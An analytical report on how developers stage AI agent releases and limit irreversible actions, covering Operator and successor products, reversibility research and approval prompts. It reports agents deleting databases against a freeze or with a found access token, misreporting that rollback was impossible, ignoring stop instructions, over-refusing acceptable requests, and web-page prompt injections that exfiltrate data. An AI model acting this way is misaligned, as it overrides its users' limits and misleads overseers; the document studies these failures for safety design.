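Developers often can't learn all they need to know about an agent's safety before release, because some failures appear only when real people use it. If the developer can learn nothing without a release, it faces the same choice next period, with one period fewer in which to benefit. Releasing then would be worth −12 and never releasing is worth 0, so a developer that waits would never release. A delay in which nobody runs tests or repairs anything has the same weakness, even if it looks responsible.

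A small release can avoid much of this problem. Suppose the developer gives the agent to 1% of users in the first period. Assume that this is enough to reveal whether the agent is harmful, and that harm is proportional to the number of users. A safe agent then yields 0.1 in the first period and 10 in the second, while a harmful one does damage worth 1. The average is 0.8 × 10.1 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.88, almost as good as learning whether the agent is harmful without any users. This result doesn't hold if the failure is so rare that 1% of users won't reveal it, or if one bad action can do most of the damage.

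The published version, *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), finds that the option's value stays positive under a surprisingly wide range of assumptions about how people learn. It also warns against confusing that value with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative if the information gained by waiting is worth less than what is given up to get it.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where a government that waits for better science may avoid wasting money on controls but allows warming to continue. Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that might help a blind person navigate busy staircases. If someone falls and is injured while the developer is still testing, releasing the agent later won't undo the injury. In the original example, releasing now becomes the better choice if delay does harm worth more than 12.

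### What would count as proof

The rule of three implies that no finite number of passed tests can show that an agent will never fail. Testing is even less conclusive if an agent learns the wrong goal, as Bengio worries, because it could still pass every test that resembles its training.

Developers can give firmer guarantees about what an agent cannot do. An agent with no means of sending messages can't email anyone, and one with a $50 spending limit that the bank enforces can't spend $5,000. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents stay within such limits and cannot override them. This kind of proof is feasible for specific harms, but it gets harder as the agent gains tools, which are much of what people want from it.

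Somebody also has to judge the evidence. OpenAI did this itself when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Bengio would give the role to independent experts, much as outside authorities certify aircraft before they carry passengers. Independent review removes a conflict of interest, but the experts would still need a standard for how much risk to accept.

Bengio has sometimes written as though no risk were acceptable. In an October letter to AI researchers, *Bengio* (2026), he wrote that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, that standard would stop developers from releasing any agent with any chance of contributing to a catastrophe, however small. But he was writing only about catastrophes, and his proposal for compulsory insurance makes sense only if licensed systems will still cause some accidents. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe a guardrail that allows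 or blocks actions according to people's "risk tolerances".

The economic theory does give a point at which a developer should stop testing and release. If the irreversible harm has size C and the other numbers are as before, releasing now is better than waiting when the chance of harm is below 10/(10 + C). For a harm of 100, that is 1 in 11. If a period of testing brought the developer's estimate down from 20% to 5%, releasing would be worth 14 and waiting for another round of tests at most 9.5. For a harm of 1 million, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 100,000, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that something that has never happened is that unlikely.

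## The case for matching freedom to act to how far an action can be undone

The same agent can compare shoe prices, order a pair and tell a stranger where its user lives. A developer would want far more evidence before letting it share an address than before letting it compare prices, so a single decision about whether the whole agent is ready for release seems crude. People who hold the middle position in this debate would decide action by action, letting agents move fast when someone can reverse a mistake and slowing them down otherwise.

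### One-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave this idea its best-known form in his 2015 letter to the company's shareholders. He called irreversible decisions "one-way doors" and said people should make them slowly, after deliberating and consulting others. One person with good judgement, or a small group, should make reversible decisions quickly, and he called these "two-way doors". Bezos thought most decisions were reversible, and that large companies become slow and less inventive because they tend to treat such decisions as irreversible. He added in a footnote that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions fail before they get large.

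Bezos was writing about a company's choices for its own business. Releasing an agent is largely a two-way door for OpenAI, which can switch the agent off overnight, but not for someone whose address the agent has disclosed. Anyone who applies his idea to agents therefore has to ask whether each action can be undone, as well as whether the release can.

OpenAI made this case early, in its 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. The paper argued that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, and that the user should have to authorise them. Otherwise, the agent should lean towards the least disruptive way of reaching its goal. People should always be able to stop it. The paper also noted that users need enough context to understand what they are approving.

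### Operator: ask, watch or refuse

OpenAI had to turn these principles into product rules in January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. The company said it was releasing Operator slowly for safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025).

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's published account of the agent's tests, risks and safeguards, describes how it sorted actions by how much harm they could do, to the user or anyone else, and how easily someone could reverse the result. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. On some sites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services, the user also had to supervise in a "watch mode" that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left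 the page. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse other tasks, including bank transactions and stock trading. According to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, Operator also declined to make decisions on job applications and asked the user to step in when a site required a password or payment details.

OpenAI also measured how often the agent went wrong without these safeguards. It ran the agent on 100 tasks like those it expected from users and found 13 errors, eight of them reversible within a few minutes. It judged the other five to be possibly severe or at least partly irreversible. In those five, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice stripped the labels from a large batch of emails, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food. A user can correct the reminder in seconds, but only if they notice the mistake before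 they miss the dose.

The test covered only 100 tasks, so the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI estimated that asking for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%, which would leave 0.5 serious errors in every 100 tasks. A reduction that large is unlikely if users are careless. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If users caught only half of the mistakes it asked them about, 2.7 serious errors would remain in every 100 tasks.

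Operator's caution led it to refuse 45% of acceptable requests in one OpenAI test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. Futurism complained that requiring confirmation undermined the whole premise of an agent acting on someone's behalf.

### What OpenAI loosened and tightened

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool in a product called ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and read from connected services such as Gmail. OpenAI had first released Operator to a limited group, but it gave ChatGPT agent to three tiers of paying subscribers within days. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) concedes that, even with stronger safeguards, the extra tools and wider audience raised the overall risk.

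The main rules stayed in place, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports reassuring results for the most important ones. In tests, the agent asked before every financial transaction and every change to who could see a file, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Across a wider range of actions, it asked 91% of the time, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. It was less dependable at refusing, turning down 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator.

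Leaking private information is the most obvious example of an action that can't be undone. In one set of attacks, web pages contained instructions for the agent to fetch private data and hand it over. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for the newer version of Operator. These figures are for the model alone, without monitors and approval prompts. At launch, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not extract it, and limited the code-running tool to downloading images and certain datasets.

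OpenAI wrote that it "may revisit" these two limits and watch mode. It expected to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. Treating the safeguards as a starting point fits the middle position well, as long as changes to them are based on evidence about safety and not just on user impatience.

OpenAI later replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work. The new tool waits for users to approve "important actions", but its scheduled tasks can continue while they are away, according to *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*.

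Dots, which followed in September 2026, go further. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* had advised users to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything," but its *Introducing dots* describes the new agents as "built to handle everything".

An agent that works around the clock can't depend on someone watching the page, so OpenAI needed other limits. TechSpot reports that when a dot does research nobody asked for, its tools are read-only. It can't send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Any action that follows from the research goes through a separate check. Users must approve purchases and change passwords themselves. OpenAI says they can also write Custom Rules for their dots. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved.

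| | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | A limited group | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | Pro and Business Premium subscribers |
| Purchases | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first |
| Passwords | User enters them | User enters them | User makes any changes |
| User absent | Pauses on sensitive sites | Pauses on sensitive sites | Keeps working, with read-only tools for unsolicited research |

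Supervision loosens the most, since a dot can work for hours with nobody watching. The read-only rule does tighten control, and it is probably a more reliable safeguard than a trained habit of asking, because a model may fail to ask before it sends an email but can't send one without a tool for sending. Reading can still do some harm, because what an agent reads may end up in a message it writes later.

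Reversibility explains only part of this design. Shoppers can usually return shoes, yet all three products require the user's approval before buying them. OpenAI seems to give a lot of weight to how much a mistake would annoy the user, which is understandable in a consumer product but is different from whether the mistake can be undone.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes these choices more generally. It ranks systems by what is left for the user to do, whereas Mitchell and colleagues ranked them by what the model decides. The essay illustrates each level with the same request for a research report.

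| User's role | What the user does | How the agent works on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work | Suggests searches and summarises pages on request |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Reads reports while the user analyses data |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but can't take over | Drafts a plan, then asks which topics to explore further |
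| Approver | Deals with obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | Chooses sources and data alone, then asks for a password or confirmation of the format |
| Observer | Watches, and can only shut the agent off | Produces the whole report without help |

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a fairly weak one can run unattended if its task is simple enough. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to act intentionally. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools, so an agent that can only use a calculator has little of it, even if it runs all day without supervision.

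This distinction is useful for the middle position because it lets developers adjust autonomy and agency separately. A dot doing unsolicited research has a lot of autonomy and little agency. To buy something, it gets a more powerful tool but has to involve the user. The essay likewise suggests the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions, and suggests that full autonomy may be justified where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

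To enforce such limits, the essay proposes autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, certify the agent's maximum level in a given setting. A new tool or setting would require renewal.

The proposed test for assigning levels is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then a person gives it progressively more help until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs but not how much harm its failures cause. If the pass mark were 95%, an agent could qualify for the observer level even if it disclosed somebody's address in some of the tasks it failed.

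### Earning permission

Products already let users widen an agent's permissions as they come to trust it. *Use Grok Bot* describes an agent from xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. An automatic review checks each action, and most go ahead without the user. For the rest, the user sees a card showing the details of the action, sometimes with a warning such as "This can't be undone". The user can allow the action once or choose "Always allow", which saves a rule for similar actions later.

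Elsewhere in its guidance, xAI recommends explicit limits on actions such as sending messages, publishing, spending money, deleting data and accepting legal terms. It also warns that an approval does not reverse work already completed. By default, OpenAI's agents for businesses need human approval for any action that changes something, but whoever sets up the agent can alter this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

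How good a record should an agent need before it can stop asking? Suppose the agent makes a mistake with probability p, the user would spot the mistake with probability q if asked, the mistake would cost L, and answering the prompt costs c. Asking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c

Suppose the user takes 20 seconds to answer the agent and always spots mistakes. If ordering the wrong shoes wastes three hours, the agent should keep asking until its failure rate falls below 1 in 540. If disclosing an address does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours, the rate has to fall below 1 in 180,000.

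By the rule of three, a developer would need about 1,600 purchases without a mistake to be 95% confident that its agent meets the standard for shoes, and 540,000 messages without a mistake for the standard for addresses. One user can't build up a record like that. Somebody who has watched 20 purchases go well can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, so pressing "Always allow" at that point rests mostly on trust. A developer can pool the records of many users, so it is much better placed to decide when an agent should have more freedom.

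If users hardly ever spot a certain mistake, q in the formula is close to zero and asking them wastes their time. The developer then needs another safeguard, such as taking the tool away, rather than letting the agent go ahead without asking.

A good record can also go out of date. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model's withheld successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Months of good behaviour by the older model would be weak evidence about a more persistent one. That is a good reason to require renewal of developers' certificates, and users' saved rules ought to need renewal too.

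### Widening access in stages

Developers can limit how many people have an agent as well as what it may do. OpenAI had told Operator's outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and it accepted that their findings might therefore miss the worst risks. It gave this as its reason for starting with a limited group of real users, whom it could monitor closely to find some of what the testers had missed.

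The earlier example of a release to 1% of users shows why this is attractive. If the first group is instead any share f of users, and the other numbers stay the same, the plan is worth

0.8 × (10f + 10) − 0.2 × 100f = 8 − 12f

Releasing the agent to 1% of users gives the same value as before, 7.88, which is nearly as much as waiting, and the developer doesn't have to learn anything before releasing it. Releasing it to 10% would reduce the value to 6.8, so the developer should choose the smallest group that will reveal the problem.

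A developer can limit both what an agent may do and how many people may use it. If an agent may write emails but not send them, the developer can learn from mistakes that users correct before they reach anyone. The developer could give that version to many people at little risk, then let agents send emails unaided for a much smaller group.

### Where the position is vulnerable

All of this assumes that someone can tell in advance which actions are reversible. That would have been difficult in an April 2026 case described by Patrick Lambert, a programmer who built his own assistant. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) writes that a company founder said a coding agent had deleted his firm's entire database and all of its backups with a single command. Because a deleted database can be restored from a backup, a rule might allow deletions whenever a backup exists, and that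 rule would have permitted this command.

Lambert also mentions a Meta employee whose agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop. He concludes that a model can't be its own guardrail, because it weighs an instruction not to do something against everything else it has learned. The software around the model has to enforce the limit. That is sound advice once someone has classified an action correctly, but it doesn't help them classify it.

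The position also assumes that users consider each request before approving it. The Knight Institute essay warns that bored users may approve whatever appears, and that an agent with goals of its own could exploit this to gain more freedom. If users stop reading the prompts, the agent is in practice making purchases alone, even when they require approval.

Staged release depends on the small-group trial to reveal failures. The trial may miss a harmful agent, and the developer would then release it to everyone. With the numbers above, staged release loses money on average unless the trial has at least a 60% chance of catching the problem.

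The value of a small trial depends heavily on how many failures people report. One per cent of Muse's 2.5 million daily users is 25,000 people, whose agents would take about 30 million actions in a month at 40 a day each. A fault that occurs once in 10 million actions should appear about three times. If people report every failure, the developer has a 95% chance of learning of the fault, and the plan is worth about 6.9. If they report only one failure in ten, the chance drops to 26% and the plan is worth about −6.8. That is worse than the −4 from releasing to everybody at once, because the developer learns little from the trial and most users go without the benefits while it runs.

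A small group of early users may also be unrepresentative of later ones. The first individuals to get Dots paid at least $100 a month, and they may well have been more comfortable with software, and quicker to notice a strange request, than the people who joined on the $20 plan. Criminals also have little reason to design a scam for an agent that a few thousand people use, but a very good reason once it has access to the bank cards of millions.

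## How much of what agents do can be undone

A rule that slows agents down before irreversible actions is practical only if such actions are fairly rare. Otherwise, users would constantly have to approve actions. The largest count so far suggests that irreversible actions are rare, but it comes from a company that sells agents, and it covers programming more than any other kind of work.

### Eight actions in a thousand

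Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's Claude models as agents. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual instructions that a model gives to its tools. The calls came through the interface that other companies use to build Claude into their products. The sample covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could look at each call only in isolation. They also studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions.

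Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they had Claude classify each action from its context. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The researchers treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because their checks showed that Claude sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when none was involved. Estimated involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

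People gave Claude Code more freedom as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks the experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong.

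This is a sensible way to supervise programming, because programmers can test code before anyone relies on it. It is less reassuring for an agent that sends messages, because interrupting the agent doesn't recall messages it has already sent. There may also be a lot to undo by the time somebody steps in. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

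### How far to trust the figure

A few labelling errors can change a share this small a lot. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible action in 200 as irreversible, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.8%. If it missed half of the truly irreversible actions, the real share could be twice as high. Anthropic validated the labels against internal data where it could, but Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

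The mix of work matters more, because software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and one programming task can involve hundreds of file edits, each counted as a separate call. An agent that sends an invoice might need only five calls, one of them irreversible. Agents that run errands for consumers therefore probably take irreversible actions more often than average. If none of the programming calls were irreversible, about 1.6% of the other calls would be.

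Evidence from other developers' tools shows that agents do more than they used to, but it doesn't measure how much of what they do can be undone. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, 90% of which were for software work. Most of the tools that change things support medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, but Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

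### From single actions to whole tasks

People give agents tasks, and a task can take many actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the same arithmetic as for repeated tests gives the chance that a task of 50 actions contains at least one irreversible action:

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

| Actions in the task | At least one irreversible, if 0.8% are | At least one irreversible, if 1.6% are |
|---|---|---|
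| 10 | 8% | 15% |
| 50 | 33% | 55% |
| 200 | 80% | 96% |

The calculation assumes that irreversible actions are scattered at random. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent that sends one email may well send several. A 50-action task contains 0.4 irreversible actions on average either way, but if they always came in batches of four, only about one task in ten would contain any.

Most irreversible actions, such as sending a correct invoice, are what the user wanted. The problem is actions that are both irreversible and wrong. Suppose again that Muse's users generate 100 million actions a day. If 0.8% were irreversible, that would be 800,000 actions, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about 800 of them mistakes. A developer could therefore truthfully report that more than 99% of its agent's actions are reversible while the agent makes hundreds of irreversible mistakes every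 day.

### What it takes to restore something

So far "irreversible" has meant whatever Claude took it to mean. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a stricter definition. They work at Two Much Labs in Singapore and published their paper in November. They argue that an action is exactly restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
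- Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent changes a figure in a company's price list. A log of the change satisfies the first condition, but the agent may not have permission to edit the list again. Even if it does, a customer may already have ordered at the wrong price.

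Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes and propose a different amount of freedom for each. They also compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents can use and gave each a provisional class.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested freedom | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
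| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in R4. Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of actions, whereas the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. An agent could have several R4 tools and still mostly read files. The registry also classifies a tool by its broadest effect, so a tool that can run any command on a database belongs in R4 even if most of its commands are harmless.

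People may find it hard to apply the classes consistently. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with help from an AI system, and 75 of his 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry. He rated 67 tools higher and six lower. Many differences depended on whether to assume that an outsider might notice a change. The match rate isn't an estimate of the registry's accuracy, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, and those are likely to be difficult to judge. It also isn't a test of independent agreement, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches after seeing the AI's suggestions.

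Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether their system would reduce the number of approval prompts, which is much of the middle position's appeal. They replayed records of 2,158 runs by an older Claude model. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, a simple rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped for approval 1,895 times. Their system would have stopped 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule.

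The system did better on attacks. In the 29 runs where the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action, it would have paused before every one of those actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule. It would have paused before the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak, since an agent may put private information into the address. This precaution is useful, but it comes from tracking what an agent has read rather than from knowing which actions someone can reverse.

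### When undoing a mistake destroys someone's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's mistake after something else has changed. An agent edits a file, and a colleague later improves a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brings back the original file exactly, which removes the agent's edit but also erases the colleague's improvement. This happened in all four versions of the test.

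A more careful method compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removes only the agent's change. It preserved the colleague's work in all four versions. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

Databases and version-control systems can fail in the same way. In one test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but also destroyed the row. In another, a contributor saved a change after the agent did, and the standard undo command removed the contributor's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

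Seemingly trivial actions, such as closing a browser tab, can be hard to classify as reversible or irreversible too. In tests, reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich text editor.

An action that can be undone at first may become irreversible within hours, because a colleague has built on it or a customer has read it. A label that a developer attaches to a tool in advance can't capture this change. Detecting mistakes quickly therefore lets a developer reverse more of them, even if the agent is no more accurate.

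### Borrowing from databases

Database engineers have worked on similar problems for decades. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, in which each step of a long process has a matching step that compensates for it. If a travel agent's software books a hotel and a car but can't get a flight, it cancels the car and then the hotel.

*CoAgent* (2026) adapts this for several agents working on one system. It divides each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second carries out the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for instance, the tool copies its structure and contents. The system discards the copy once the agent's session is complete, and after that the tool can no longer restore the database. The system also labels external email and payments as unrecoverable, and holds them back until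 the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that controls other programs by clicking and typing, as a person would. When a user asks to go back, the system shows which steps it can restore or compensate for and which it can't. This modest feature is valuable because a single "undo" button could easily make people think everything had been put right.

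Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider users who change their minds halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes, much like those of Waghmare and Sufi, and argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". An agent can easily adapt if it has only read web pages and drafted files. If it has paid a caterer, adapting may mean paying a cancellation fee. If it has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, no agent can fully satisfy them. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it explains why better models alone won't solve the problem.

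Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed, goes back to just before it, and compensates for steps where necessary. When a user in one simulated run switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, the agent kept eight completed steps and compensated for one. Over 144 runs each, this method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were about equally good. The tools were simulated, so cancelling a booking always worked as designed, but a real venue might keep the deposit or not answer the phone.

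*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether an agent's action can be undone before the agent takes it. A person first records which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes an action, the program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible action or an effect outside the system scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

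This kind of caution can make agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The check improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings, but in the shop, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The check often blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the system, even though these can be legitimate requests. Customers also use returns to undo mistaken purchases, so the check was blocking one of the most common ways to compensate for an error.

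Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In a separate test, the researchers allowed only exact reversals. No airline action had one, so the program refused nearly every change, yet the score rose about as much as it did with the full method (0.087 and 0.080). The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm either version prevented.

All of these methods have trouble with actions that reach outside the system, such as sending a mistaken message to an outsider. The papers that propose the methods classify such actions differently.

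| Proposal | How it treats a message to an outsider |
|---|---|
| *CoAgent* | Unrecoverable, so other agents' work must finish first |
| *Task-State Governance* | Compensable, if a cancellation message can follow it |
| Zhai and colleagues | Compensable by sending a correction |
| Kang and colleagues | Zero for any effect outside the system, so refused |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Irreversible, even if the sender can delete it |

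The disagreement is partly about words, but messages also differ in how much a correction can fix. If an agent emails a friend the wrong time for dinner, a second email fixes nearly everything, but it can't undo sending that friend someone else's medical results. The agent uses the same tool for both emails, so a developer who classifies actions by tool will misclassify one of them.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to undo external effects.

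### Two deleted databases

In two well-known cases, an agent deleted a company's live database. The deletions looked irreversible, but both companies got their data back.

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his database, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. The database contained data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data. He did so the day after the deletion, according to Particle News' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own instructions had already described the rollback feature.

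Lemkin might have lost the data by believing the agent. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly concludes from the case that people should prepare ways to recover before anything goes wrong, and keep them separate from the agent. His *Remediation* also describes a user who asked Google's Gemini coding agent to move some files. The agent tried to create a new folder and failed, but carried on as though it had succeeded. It then destroyed the files one at a time by moving them to the folder that didn't exist. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it was still wrong about what it had done and looked for the files in the missing folder.

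The second case is the April 2026 deletion that Lambert described, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with a Claude model. The agent deleted the company's database and its backups in nine seconds with one command to Railway, which hosted them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

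The agent had been trying to fix something unrelated. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave it control of everything in the account. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once.

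Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the latest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't restore the rest. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups. The disruption had lasted more than 30 hours and halted operations for some of PocketOS's customers.

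Another Railway customer had deleted data the same way two weeks earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told this customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and his public account of the incident drew a lot of attention. Nobody has shown that this explains the different outcomes, but the two cases suggest that whether a deletion is reversible can depend on how hard someone at another company is willing to try.

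Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, PocketOS's data was never restorable, because Crane couldn't put it back himself. It was hard to recover, and he was fortunate that Railway managed it. Railway has since made the same deletion much safer. It announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions by programs now also take 48 hours to become final, and Abdelwahab adds that it delays the deletion of backups too. These changes work without any improvement to the agent's model. Zhai and colleagues likewise ask developers to build tools whose actions can be undone and to put off irreversible steps for as long as possible.

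### Harms that resist repair

Both databases could be restored because a usable copy survived. Without a copy, the work is lost. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the reported loss of a finished season and months of work. This is terrible for the people involved, but it is also one of the easier kinds of loss to prevent, because storage is cheap and an agent can't delete a backup it can't reach.

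Lost time is harder to remedy. PocketOS recovered its data but not the 30 hours, and a car rental business that couldn't serve its customers on a Saturday can't go back and serve them. Somebody can compensate the business for its losses if they are small enough, but money does much less to make up for a medical appointment or filing deadline that a person missed because of the delay.

A mistake also becomes harder to undo once other people rely on it. If an agent wrongly accepts a flat on its user's behalf, the user may be able to withdraw an hour later with an apology. After a week, the landlord may have turned away every other applicant, and reversing the acceptance would require the cooperation of people who have made other plans.

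Disclosure is the hardest action to undo. When Muse gave a stranger its user's address, no backup or refund could have made the stranger forget it. The user could move house to limit the harm, but that would be very expensive.

Whether a mistake can be undone doesn't show how serious it is. A thank-you note sent to the wrong person is irreversible but almost harmless, while a database deletion can do real damage even if someone reverses it after 30 hours. Developers need to estimate both reversibility and harm. If they consider only reversibility, they will interrupt users over trivial messages and let an agent carry out a reversible action that could shut down a business for a day.

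A delay like Railway's would also prevent some disclosures. An email service could hold an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, giving the user time to cancel a mistaken one. But the delay helps only if someone looks at the message before it goes out, and Muse and Dots work while their users are asleep or busy.

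## Whether asking the user for approval keeps the user in control

An approval prompt makes the user the last check on an agent, but a person who taps "allow" without reading has checked nothing.

An approval means little unless the user sees the request, understands what the action will do, has time to think about it and can easily refuse. The agent must then do what the user approved and nothing more. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, gives similar conditions and adds that people must be able to step in before a small error becomes a serious one.

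Researchers have tested most of these conditions, usually on programmers, who were among the first people to answer such prompts all day.

### A 97% approval rate

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work.

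The approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems of whether users read an agent's requests. If 1 request in 500 is harmful, a user who reads every request and rejects only the harmful ones will still approve 99.8% of requests. Users also reject safe plans because they want something different. To find out whether users read the requests, someone has to insert a harmful one and see whether they reject it.

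Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, since five in six testers missed the command even early on. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automatic system. But real users could do several times better than 13.6% and still miss most dangerous commands.

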